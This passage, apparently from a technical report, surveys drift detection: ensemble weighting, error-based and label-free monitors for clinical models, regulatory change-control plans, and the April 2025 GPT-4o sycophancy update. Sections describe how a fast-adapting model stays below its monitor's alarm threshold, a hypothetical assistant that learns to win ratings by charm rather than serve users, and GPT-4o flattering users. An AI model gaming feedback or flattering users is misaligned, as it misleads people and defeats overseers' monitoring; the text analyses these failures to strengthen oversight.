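An *ensemble*, a group of models that vote, can forget selectively. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes several ways to do this. In Dynamic Weighted Majority, for example, a member's vote might grow by 10% after each correct prediction and shrink by 10% after each wrong one. After ten predictions, a member that was always right would have about seven times the influence of one that was always wrong.

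The Accuracy Weighted Ensemble weights each member by how much lower its squared error is than that of random guessing on the latest block of data. The error is based on the probability given to the correct class, so random guessing has an error of 0.25 when two classes are equally common. A member that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 has an error of 0.01 and receives a weight of 0.24. If a member gives it a probability of 0.5, it does no better than guessing and the ensemble drops it.

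The *Adaptive Random Forest* combines voting with drift detection. Its decision trees learn from every new example, and each has its own ADWIN detector. When a tree's detector gives a warning, the forest starts training a replacement in the background, which takes over if the detector confirms the drift. The other trees stay in place, so the forest keeps most of what it has learned.

### Whether detection is worth the trouble

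Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that drift detection is ill-posed, first because a detector compares two samples of past data and the result depends on how someone chose them. In their example, a measurement's true average climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If a detector splits this window in two to compare the beginning with the end, the averages of the two parts differ by about 5, half the true change, wherever the split falls. A split in the middle gives averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, and a split near the end gives about 5 and 10.

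Researchers usually can't check a drift detector's alarms, because real streams don't come with a record of when the world changed. Instead, they often test a detector by whether it improves a model's accuracy. But a detector that goes off at random also triggers retraining, and retraining on fresh data often improves accuracy anyway. Bifet made this point in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), where a "non-change detector" improved a classifier's accuracy.

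Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, tested this question on 500 artificial streams whose changes were known. A mock detector raised alarms at random, and each alarm triggered a rebuild of the classifier. Higher accuracy went with fewer missed drifts but also with more false alarms. Choosing a detector by accuracy alone could therefore lead to one that goes off far too often.

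Gower-Winter and colleagues then compared 22 methods on eleven streams of real or partly real data, including electricity prices, weather records, typing patterns and insect sensors. The streams had between 1,600 and 581,012 examples. Five detectors, among them DDM and ADWIN, each triggered resets of two standard models. Other versions of those models reset on a schedule, with no detector. The researchers also tested adaptive forests and three ordinary random forests, which differed in how often they trained and on which data:

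- a static forest trained once, on the first 100 examples
- a "recent data" forest retrained at fixed intervals on the latest block of examples
- an "all data" forest retrained at the same intervals on everything so far

The interval was 50 examples on most streams and longer on three large ones.

The Adaptive Random Forest had the best median rank, 2. The all-data forest tied for second at 3 with the Aggregated Mondrian Forest, which learns continuously without a detector. The recent-data forest followed at 4. The best combinations of a detector and a single model had a median rank of 9, and the static forest had a median rank of 14. The next table gives accuracy on six of the streams.

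| Stream | Static forest | Retrained on recent data | Retrained on all data | Adaptive Random Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rialto | 14.2% | 80.3% | 81.3% | 72.8% |
| Insects, incremental drift | 19.3% | 58.4% | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| Keystroke | 51.9% | 81.7% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Electricity | 62.6% | 81.9% | 78.2% | 88.3% |
| Yoga | 60.0% | 62.9% | 79.0% | 68.8% |
| Ozone | 92.3% | 91.6% | 92.6% | 92.3% |

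On Rialto, a static forest, which never updated, did little better than the 10% accuracy it would have scored by always predicting the most common class. Its accuracy on the ozone data was much higher, but this shows little because always predicting the most common class scores 92.3% there. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, the static forest scored zero on the ozone data and its median rank fell to 20.

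Much of the Adaptive Random Forest's lead in this comparison came from learning after every example, while the retrained forests were updated only on a schedule. When the researchers limited the adaptive forests to scheduled updates too, one of the two retrained forests came first on all eleven streams. The Adaptive Random Forest's accuracy on a stream of forest-cover data fell from 89.4% to 69.7%.

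The all-data forest did better in eight of those eleven comparisons. This suggests most of the old examples were still useful, as expected if the drift was mainly virtual or earlier conditions returned. But when people's wishes change, training on all the data would mix old wishes with new ones.

The experiment is weaker evidence against detectors than its headline result suggests. It did not use detectors to trigger retraining of an ordinary random forest, so the comparison mixes the benefit of scheduled retraining with that of a better model. When every method used the same incremental decision tree, all five detectors ranked ahead of scheduled resets. With the simpler probabilistic model, scheduled resets beat DDM and ADWIN but lost to two newer detectors. The researchers also left every method at its default settings. The results strongly support choosing a good model and retraining it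 regularly, but they do not show that detection adds nothing.

Gower-Winter and colleagues still see value in drift detection, but they think its current purpose is wrong, because a yes-or-no alarm about when something changed is little help in deciding what to do. They would prefer methods that identify where and how the data changed, so that a model can exploit the pattern. This information matters even more for objectives, because only some causes of rising errors call for a new objective.

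Alarms also prompt a person to check whether the objective is still right, a benefit that these accuracy comparisons don't measure. Scheduled retraining can replace an alarm as the trigger for an update, but it doesn't prompt this check.

### How a fast learner hides drift from its monitor

An alarm meant for people can fail if the model adapts too well. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, attached an outside monitor to an Adaptive Random Forest of ten trees. The monitor accumulated excess errors much as Page-Hinkley does, but against a fixed reference:

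$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - p_0 - \delta)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $p_0$ is the normal error rate. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches the threshold $\lambda$.

The expected delay follows directly. If drift raises the error rate by $\Delta e$ and the rise lasts, the sum grows by $\Delta e - \delta$ per step on average. Starting from zero, it therefore reaches the threshold after about

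$$\frac{\lambda}{\Delta e - \delta}$$

steps. With a threshold of 50, a jump of 0.33 and a tolerance of 0.01, that is $50/0.32$, or about 156 steps.

An adaptive forest may not keep making errors for that long. Suppose it recovers after 60 steps. The sum reaches about 19 and then drains away by 0.01 per step, and the alarm never goes off at the right time. Chance alone is unlikely to make up the difference. If the error lasts $W$ steps and the sum starts at zero, Minato and colleagues prove that the probability of an alarm in that period is at most

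$$W\exp\left(-\frac{2}{W}\bigl(\lambda - (\Delta e - \delta)W\bigr)^2\right)$$

as long as the expected sum stays below the threshold. With the same numbers, the limit is about 15% for an error that lasts 100 steps and practically zero for one that lasts 60. The sum may still wander over the threshold much later, but such an alarm says nothing about when the change happened.

In the experiment, each example had two random features, and its class depended on whether their sum was above a boundary. The researchers moved the boundary abruptly so that the forest's error jumped by 0.33, then replayed the same streams with parts of the forest's adaptation switched off. At a threshold of 50, the monitor's results were:

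| What the forest could do after the change | Drifts detected |
|---|---|
| Update its trees and replace them freely | 0 of 100 |
| Update its trees and make only the first replacement | 18 of 100 |
| Update its trees but replace none | 49 of 100 |

Ordinary learning in the surviving trees removed 98.6% of the excess errors, while the first tree replacement removed only 0.71%. Yet allowing that replacement lowered the detection rate by 31 percentage points, probably because many runs had barely reached the threshold without it.

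The paradox in the title is that bigger changes can be harder to detect. A bigger jump adds more to the sum at each step, but it also makes the forest adapt sooner. The sum peaked at about 5 for the smallest changes and about 33 for jumps between 0.19 and 0.25, but at only 19 for a jump of 0.50. These peaks are consistent with the full error lasting around 140 steps at a jump of 0.25 and around 40 at 0.50. With a threshold of 25, the monitor caught none of the small drifts, 92% of those near 0.33, and only 4% of those at 0.50.

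In a second experiment, on simulated financial data, the Page-Hinkley test detected none of 1,080 drifts when it monitored the Adaptive Random Forest. It detected 932 when it monitored a single incremental tree and 913 when it monitored a static forest, neither of which had internal drift detectors. EDDM, a relative of DDM that tracks the distance between errors, detected 882 drifts with the single tree and none with the adaptive forest. By the same argument, DDM should also be vulnerable, but the researchers did not report its results because it raised too many false alarms on these streams with either model.

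Detectors that compare windows avoid this mechanism because they do not need errors to accumulate. ADWIN detected 1,063 of the 1,080 drifts with the adaptive forest, compared with 959 with the static one. KSWIN, which compares the whole distribution of values in two windows, detected all of them. But an external ADWIN misses more than half of the largest drifts if it tests only every 32 steps (a default in one popular library) while the forest's own detectors test at every step. KSWIN's perfect score came from streams with no errors before the change. On streams with some background error, it raised eight or nine false alarms per thousand steps and caught 71% of drifts, compared with 89% for ADWIN and 93% for the cumulative monitor.

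Detectors that monitor only the inputs also avoid the problem, but they miss any change in the correct answers that doesn't also change the inputs. They are most useful where labels are missing or late, as with the clinical models in the next section.

A different failure occurred on real data, a stream of insect measurements with a single gradual change. Page-Hinkley raised 86 alarms when it monitored the adaptive forest and seven when it monitored a single tree. The forest's normal error rate was high enough to make it replace trees unnecessarily, and each new, poorly trained tree caused a burst of errors that looked like drift. A person who received that many alarms for one change would probably stop reading them.

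Minato and colleagues consider several remedies. A threshold of about 22 reliably caught jumps between 0.20 and 0.40 in their artificial streams, but no threshold worked for the whole range of jumps. Monitoring a static forest removed the blind spot, but after the largest change the static forest's accuracy was about 75%, compared with 98% for the adaptive one. They also suggest delaying updates until the monitor has time to react, but nobody has tested this. Their experiments covered only decision trees and ensembles of them, mostly under abrupt drift, so it is unclear how far neural networks have the same problem.

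Comparing two models, an older idea, may avoid the loss of accuracy. Gama's survey describes pairing a stable model that has a long memory with a reactive one trained on recent data, and treating a gap between their accuracies as a sign of drift. A company could serve its users with the adaptive model and keep a frozen copy for comparison. The copy's errors would persist after a change, however fast the adaptive model recovered. The comparison is easy for a spam filter, because the company can check both models' predictions against the correct label, but harder for an agent, because nobody observes what would have followed from the actions the frozen copy proposed.

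### What an error-based alarm can reveal about a goal

In these experiments, a missed alarm did little harm to accuracy because the forest had learned the new answers. The forest had correct labels, so a restored score meant it was doing its task correctly, which may not be true of a model with a misgeneralized goal.

In the earlier CoinRun example, whether a detector catches the drift depends on what the company counts as an error. The share of levels in which the agent runs past the coin starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.5 percentage points a week. Suppose the company counts every missed coin as an error and sums the excess over the launch rate, with a tolerance of 0.005 and an alarm threshold of 50. At 1,000 levels a week, the expected sum reaches the threshold at the end of week 5. By then the agent has lost 810 points, about 1% of what it would lose by week 52 without an alarm. If the company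 instead counts an error only when the agent fails to reach the end of the level, the moved coins add no errors, and no detector would catch the drift at any threshold.

A wrong goal can even improve the measured score. Iovine and colleagues argue that a detector should respond only to rising error, since falling error requires no action. This is sensible when the labels are correct. But a news recommender like the one in the first section can lower its error by making its readers easier to predict, and a detector built on this principle would not flag the change.

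The blind spot is a further problem for systems that keep learning from the same feedback their monitors use, as a product that retrains on its users every few hours may do. Suppose the scheduling assistant from the first section learns from ratings, and a monitor counts low ratings as errors. When users start asking for video calls, the share of low ratings jumps by 0.33, and further training brings it back to normal within 60 conversations. The sum peaks at about 19, which does not trigger an alarm. The assistant may have learned to arrange video calls, or it may have learned to be more charming when persuading people to meet in restaurants. The ratings would look the same either way, so a monitor that receives only ratings could not rule out the second outcome, though none of these stream experiments produced it.

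Checking some conversations against what users actually wanted would distinguish the two cases. Errors in the checked sample soon disappear if the assistant has learned to arrange video calls, but persist if it has only learned to get better ratings. A cumulative detector is well suited to persistent errors. At the same jump of 0.33, it needs about 156 checked conversations to raise an alarm. If people can check only one conversation in a hundred, about 15,600 will have taken place by then. A threshold of 8 would cut that to about 2,500 but cause more false alarms.

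## Clinical prediction models: monitoring without labels and updating by a pre-approved plan

Hospital prediction models rarely get labels as quickly as models in stream experiments do. A model may predict that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the confirmed diagnosis can take two weeks to reach the records. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after launch. All four deteriorated, although nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds.

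### A sepsis model that got worse in use

The sepsis model, System B in the study, covered about 26,000 patients. Its decline shows in two measures, AUROC and the calibration slope. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. It is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme.

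| Period | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Validation before launch | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| First six months of use | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| After six months | 0.75 | 0.69 |

At a slope of 0.69, two patients whose predicted odds of sepsis differ tenfold have actual odds that differ only about fivefold. In the first six months the model still ranked patients almost as well as before, but its risk estimates were already less reliable. Staff who tracked only AUROC, which measures ranking, would have noticed the problem late, and in the meantime the wrong patients would have crossed the alert threshold.

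The decline was associated with changes in how data reached the model. In System B, missing inputs had a standardized association of −0.38 with the calibration slope, compared with −0.04 for changes in patient demographics. The missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished notes. A blank laboratory field may once have meant that a doctor saw no need for the test, and later that the result was late. The same input then requires a different risk estimate. This is real drift with an unchanged goal, like the camera fault in the first section. These are associations in four systems at one organization, so they do not establish what caused the decline.

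### How late the answers come

The next table shows how long the correct answer usually took to arrive in each system. The last column estimates how many predictions each system made during its longest typical delay, based on its total volume and an observation period of 18 to 24 months.

| System | Predicted outcome | Label delay | Predictions made while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care | 1–3 days | 5,100–6,800 |
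| B | Sepsis | 3–14 days | 7,900–10,500 |
| C | Confirmed diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 7,400–9,800 |
| D | Adverse outcome within 30 days | 7–30 days | 2,800–3,700 |

Detectors that use errors, like those in the previous section, can't count them until the labels arrive. By then a faulty model may have missed a case of sepsis, and engineers can't undo that by rolling the model back.

The labels may also be wrong. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* labels cases by the Sepsis-3 clinical criteria and lists as a limitation that these criteria match physicians' manual review imperfectly. Using the model can also change the labels. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early enough to prevent sepsis, the records will show a false alarm, and a model retrained on those records could learn to stop warning about such patients.

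### What a monitor of inputs can and cannot detect

Monitoring the inputs avoids the delay because they are available immediately. But as discussed in the previous section, it can't detect a change in the correct answers that leaves the inputs unchanged.

*Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* points out that the Sepsis-3 definition appeared in 2016 and that the first consensus criteria specifically for children followed in 2024. After such a revision, some of a model's answers may be wrong even if it receives the same kinds of records as before, and nothing in those records would show the errors.

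*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) demonstrates the problem on simulated data. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Tests on the three most influential inputs found no significant change, and a monitor that checked all the inputs together never raised an alarm. Another monitor raised sporadic alarms, but it had also done so before the drift began. The simulation assumes 300 cases a day and increases the drift every 500 cases, or about every 1.7 days. With a label delay of 14 days, the drift would have increased about eight times before the first labels arrived.

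Input monitors also flag harmless changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests on inputs don't measure the model's performance, so they can prompt needless retraining. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) similarly found that, for a model that classifies tumours, a shift in the images showed that "something has changed" but did not reliably predict whether performance would suffer.

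Input monitoring is still worthwhile. In Kopanitsa's four systems, simple counts of missing and late data rose before or as calibration worsened. These counts take little effort and point to faults that somebody can fix, such as a slow laboratory feed.

### Training models to disagree

A more informative monitor tests whether the old data determine the right answers for the new cases. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) built one, called Detectron, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. It trains new models that do as well as the deployed model on the old data but contradict it as often as possible on the new data. If such models are unusually easy to train, the old data provide little information about the new cases, and the deployed model's answers for them are unreliable.

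Suppose a hospital has a model $f$, its labelled training set $\mathbf{P}$, and a batch $\mathbf{Q}$ of 50 new patients without labels. Detectron trains a new model $g$, of the same type as $f$, to minimize

$$\frac{1}{|\mathbf{P}\cup\mathbf{Q}|}\left(\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathbf{P}}\ell(g(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{x\in\mathbf{Q}}\tilde\ell(g(x),f(x))\right)$$

The first sum penalizes wrong answers on the old patients, and the second penalizes agreement with $f$ on the new ones. With only two possible answers, $\tilde\ell$ is the ordinary loss computed against the opposite of $f$'s answer. Ginsberg and colleagues set $\lambda = 1/(|\mathbf{Q}|+1)$, here 1/51. By their reasoning, contradicting $f$ on all 50 new patients lowers the total slightly less than getting one more old patient right, so accuracy on the old data takes priority.

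The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside the new patients on whom $g$ contradicts $f$, and train another model to contradict $f$ on the rest. Detectron repeats this for up to five models.
2. Record the share of the batch on which at least one model contradicted $f$.
3. Run the same procedure on 100 batches of old patients whom $f$ did not train on. This shows how much disagreement is normal.
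4. Raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than in 95% of those runs.

For example, the alarm goes off if the models contradict $f$ on 21 of the 50 new patients (42%), while the rate was below 30% in 95% of the old batches. Training has to stop early, because a flexible enough network eventually learns to contradict $f$ on every case, old or new.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts that they knew to be harmful. For the first, they applied a heart disease model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. For the second, they applied a model that detects cancer in tissue images to images from a different hospital. The third used a newly collected set of everyday photographs. The table shows how often Detectron detected each shift at a 5% false-alarm rate on unshifted data, with figures for the best competing method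 at each batch size in brackets.

| Shift | Performance before and after | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | AUROC 0.88 to 0.70 | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |
| Tissue images | Accuracy 93% to 81% | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| Photographs | Accuracy 87% to 77% | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |

These results come from a variant that measures how uncertain the models' combined predictions are. The plain disagreement rate worked about as well on most of the image tests but detected only 24%, 57% and 82% of the heart disease shifts. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) later improved the disagreement loss for problems with more than two classes, which raised detection performance on a five-class version of the heart disease data.

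The 5% false-alarm rate applies only when nothing has changed. These experiments included no harmless shift, so they do not show whether Detectron avoids raising an alarm when patients change but the model still works.

### Successors, and harmless change

Detectron also needs the training data and new training for every batch, which is awkward if a hospital can't keep old patients' records on the machine that runs the monitor. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that avoids both requirements. Its model learns a probability distribution over the outputs of its final layer instead of a single output. For each batch, D3M draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual predictions. It raises an alarm if that rate is high compared with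 the rates for 1,000 batches of old data.

D3M was inconsistent on small batches. With 50 heart disease patients it detected the shift 69% of the time on average, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 33 percentage points. With 200 cases it detected each of Detectron's three shifts at least 99% of the time. The comparison with Detectron probably favors D3M, because the experiments allowed D3M a 10% false-alarm rate, while the reported Detectron figures match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%.

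The more useful test used data from over 200,000 patients in seven hospitals and a model that predicted death within 14 days. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to later six-month periods. Its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and mixed patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died, into the test data. Performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

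A newer method is less reassuring about harmless change. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, a method for tabular foundation models, which read a table of labelled examples and classify new rows without retraining. CALD briefly adjusts part of the model to contradict its own answers on a new batch while staying correct on some labelled old cases. If the batch resembles the old data, these two aims conflict and the model gets worse on the old cases. The aims hardly conflict when the batch is very different, so CALD raises an alarm when performance on the old cases is unusually good.

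The researchers tested CALD on 14 datasets with batches of 128 and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table gives alarm rates on six of these datasets for CALD with TabICL, one of the two foundation models tested, and for a statistical test that only compares distributions.

| Shift | Change in accuracy (points) | CALD alarms | Distribution test alarms |
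|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 | 0% | 100% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 24% | 100% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Tissue images | −8.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Heart disease | −15.6 | 71% | 100% |

CALD is more selective than the distribution test, but it still raised an alarm on every batch of the diabetes data, where accuracy had improved. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues explain that CALD's signal responds to changes anywhere in the inputs, while accuracy falls only if more cases land where the model makes mistakes. The choice of foundation model also matters a great deal, since with the other one, TabPFN, CALD detected the tissue-image shift only 19% of the time.

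Whether such a monitor is better than waiting for labels depends on how long the labels take. System B saw roughly 36 to 47 new patients a day, so a batch of 128 different patients would take about three days to fill, and the earliest sepsis labels would be arriving by then. System C would fill a batch in about a day, but its labels took two to eight weeks. At a 5% false-alarm rate per batch, System B's monitor would raise five to seven false alarms a year even if nothing changed.

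None of these methods detects real drift. Ginsberg and colleagues assume that the correct answer to each input stays fixed, and the theory behind D3M relies on the same assumption. CALD's developers exclude changes in the correct answers from its scope. If the sepsis criteria were revised, every model that fits the old labels would be out of date in the same way.

### What disagreement can reveal about a goal

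Within that limit, training models to disagree is close to searching for distinguishing situations. Suppose the first section's robot, trained on blue objects with stars, follows colour, and a new batch includes blue objects with crosses. A second model can match the robot's answers on the training objects but contradict it on the new ones by following the symbol. Disagreement then rises without anyone having to guess the proxy in advance or label the objects with crosses.

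The alarm doesn't show which rule is the intended one. A robot that had correctly learned to follow the symbol would set off the same alarm, because its choices would conflict with those of a rival that followed colour. The sensible response is to show a person the disputed objects, much as in the ACE work on CoinRun, where a person was asked to choose between two reward functions.

A monitor like this would also be slow to detect gradual drift. In the earlier CoinRun example, 2.1% of levels were distinguishing in week 4. A batch of 50 would contain about one such level on average, and 35% of batches would contain none. One disputed level raises the disagreement rate by two percentage points, which ordinary variation between batches could hide.

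Disagreement among candidates cannot reveal a wrong goal that they all share. Ginsberg and colleagues give an example in which a curve separates the two classes but every candidate model can draw only straight lines. The models all classify the shifted cases the same way, so the monitor misses a harmful shift. Similarly, if the robot's camera were too coarse to show symbols, every candidate would follow colour and touch the blue cross. Ginsberg and colleagues add that models this simple often do poorly on the old data too, so people are unlikely to deploy them. This safeguard does not carry over to goals, because following colour earned a perfect score in training.

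D3M may be especially prone to this problem because it varies only the final layer, so all its candidates share the same features. If the earlier layers discard the symbol, no final layer can recover it. Trinh and colleagues suspected something similar in CoinRun, where the agent's internal representation seemed not to capture the coin. Very flexible candidates cause the opposite problem, because they can disagree about almost any unfamiliar case and make every shift look dangerous.

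The method is also harder to apply to agents than to classifiers, because two agents that choose different moves may be taking different routes to the same coin. To apply it to goals, designers would have to compare where the agents end up, which they can't do from a batch of single observations.

### Updating by a plan approved in advance

If a monitor finds a problem, retraining may help. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared a model retrained every week with one that never changed. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 without it. The calibration intercept, which should be 0, was 0.034 with retraining and 0.321 without it. So the main benefit was better calibration, the property that System B lost first.

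The manufacturer of a medical device can't simply retrain its model whenever an alarm goes off, though. In the United States, a significant change normally needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if FDA authorizes the plan, it can make those changes later without a new application. FDA finalized its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

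A plan has three parts. The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. For a hypothetical sepsis model for adults, these might be recalibrating the risk estimates every six months and retraining on recent patients using the same inputs. The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, including which data it will use and what results a new version must achieve. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. For example, recalibration could double the number of alerts on a busy ward, even if each risk estimate became more accurate.

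The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer could retrain the model on this year's adult patients, but it could not use the plan to start predicting sepsis in newborns. Changes outside the plan can require a new submission, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when they do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

This arrangement separates changes to the model from changes to its written purpose, which retraining often mixes together. The model may change to serve the purpose better as conditions drift, but anyone who needs to change the purpose must say so openly and apply again.

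### How the release rules work in practice

*AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing medical AI that changes after release, shows what such release rules could look like. In a demonstration on public sepsis data, which did not involve an authorized device, AEGIS assessed a model 11 times in succession, each time on the same 4,067 held-out patients. It rejects a version whose sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it catches, is below 0.65. The threshold for clinical review is a sensitivity of 0.66 or a specificity of 0.60. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the model correctly clears. A separate score measures drift in the data and triggers an alarm at 0.90.

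Such thresholds are clear but can be more precise than the data support. If 7% of the test patients had sepsis, there would be about 285 cases, and the gap between rejection and review would be roughly three patients. The sampling error of the sensitivity would be nearly three percentage points.

A fixed test set makes versions easy to compare and prevents a manufacturer from quietly lowering the standard. But its patients and definitions date from when it was assembled. If doctors later adopted a new definition of sepsis, the test could reject a model that had correctly learned it and pass one that had not. The protocol would need a rule for updating the test labels, and whoever wrote it would have to decide whether the new definition still fell within the intended use.

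A stable statement of purpose does not guarantee a correct objective either. The device's stated purpose might be to identify adults at risk of sepsis, while the protocol scores it against criteria that physicians' reviews sometimes contradict. Successive versions could pass every test by getting better at predicting the criteria, including where the criteria are wrong. Having physicians periodically review a sample of patients would help expose this, for the same reason that checking the scheduling assistant's conversations would.

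The guidance leaves much of the monitoring to manufacturers and hospitals. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that US and European authorities stress ongoing monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance, and that many health systems lack the staff and infrastructure to monitor models routinely. A model could therefore need a correction that the manufacturer already has permission to make, without anyone knowing.

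### Changes determined in advance under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and a "substantial modification" requires a new one. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. The Act counts an unplanned change as substantial if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Both the US and EU approaches let a model change within limits set beforehand and treat a new purpose as a reason for a new review.

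The EU provision specifies which changes are exempt, but the much more detailed FDA guidance also explains how to justify, test and release them. Medical devices in the EU must also follow the rules on changes in separate device legislation, even when the AI Act exempts a change.

The AI Act's provision also does not yet apply to medical devices. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to AI in such products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. US manufacturers can already use a predetermined plan.

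Both approaches require the manufacturer to list the changes beforehand, which is feasible for a sepsis model with a fixed set of inputs and one kind of output. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) considers general-purpose models that could learn new abilities from their users after release. An audit before launch would cover only the model's abilities at that time, and each user's copy might develop differently. The developer could still commit in advance to tests and limits, but would struggle to write the description of modifications because it would not know what the model would learn.

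## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a live objective reweighted

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had changed the mixture of rewards used in training, while OpenAI's existing written rule against flattery stayed in force throughout. Unlike the medical manufacturers in the previous section, OpenAI could change its training objective without applying to a regulator.

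AI researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user jokingly proposed opening a café that served soggy cereal, the chatbot called the idea promising.

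### From rollout to rollback

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Started the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Saturday 26 April | Monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation |
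| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published a first, short explanation |

The longer account followed on 2 May. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared it to a good outage postmortem, though the fault it described was in the model's personality.

### How several rewards become one

OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's written rules, and whether users like them. OpenAI has not published the weights or the formula that combines them. A common choice, which *GDPO* (2026) describes, is a weighted sum:

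$$r_{\text{sum}} = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \cdots + w_n r_n$$

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It does not explain what that signal measured.

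A new weight can reverse which answer scores higher overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has two answers to the question about the cereal café. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The weights on the two signals add up to 1.

| Weight on user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
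|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Candid |
| 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.64 | Candid |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattering |
| 0.35, if users rate the flattering answer 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.675 | Flattering |

The order flips when the weight on feedback passes 0.375, although neither answer has changed. The last row illustrates a different problem. OpenAI reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, and that they may have tipped the balance in combination. Suppose the model can use its memory of past conversations to tailor its praise, which raises the flattering answer's user rating from 0.9 to 1.0. That makes no difference if feedback has no weight, and a weight of 0.35 is harmless without the tailored praise, but the two together make flattery win. (The real evidence about memory is weaker. OpenAI saw it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.)

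A signal's weight also doesn't fully determine its influence. *GDPO* reports that if one objective is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that the GRPO training algorithm gives the most influence to whichever reward varies most. It is unclear whether either effect contributed here, but a developer could not assume that user feedback would have little influence just because its weight was modest.

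One remedy that *GDPO* describes is to grant the easier reward only when the harder one passes a threshold. In the café example, user feedback might count only if the answer scored at least 0.7 on the primary signal. With user feedback weighted at 0.40, the flattering answer's total would then fall from 0.66 to 0.30, and the candid answer's would stay at 0.64.

### How training amplifies a mild preference for agreement

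Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a learned reward makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with probability $p$ before this training and $p'$ after it. In their idealized setting,

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

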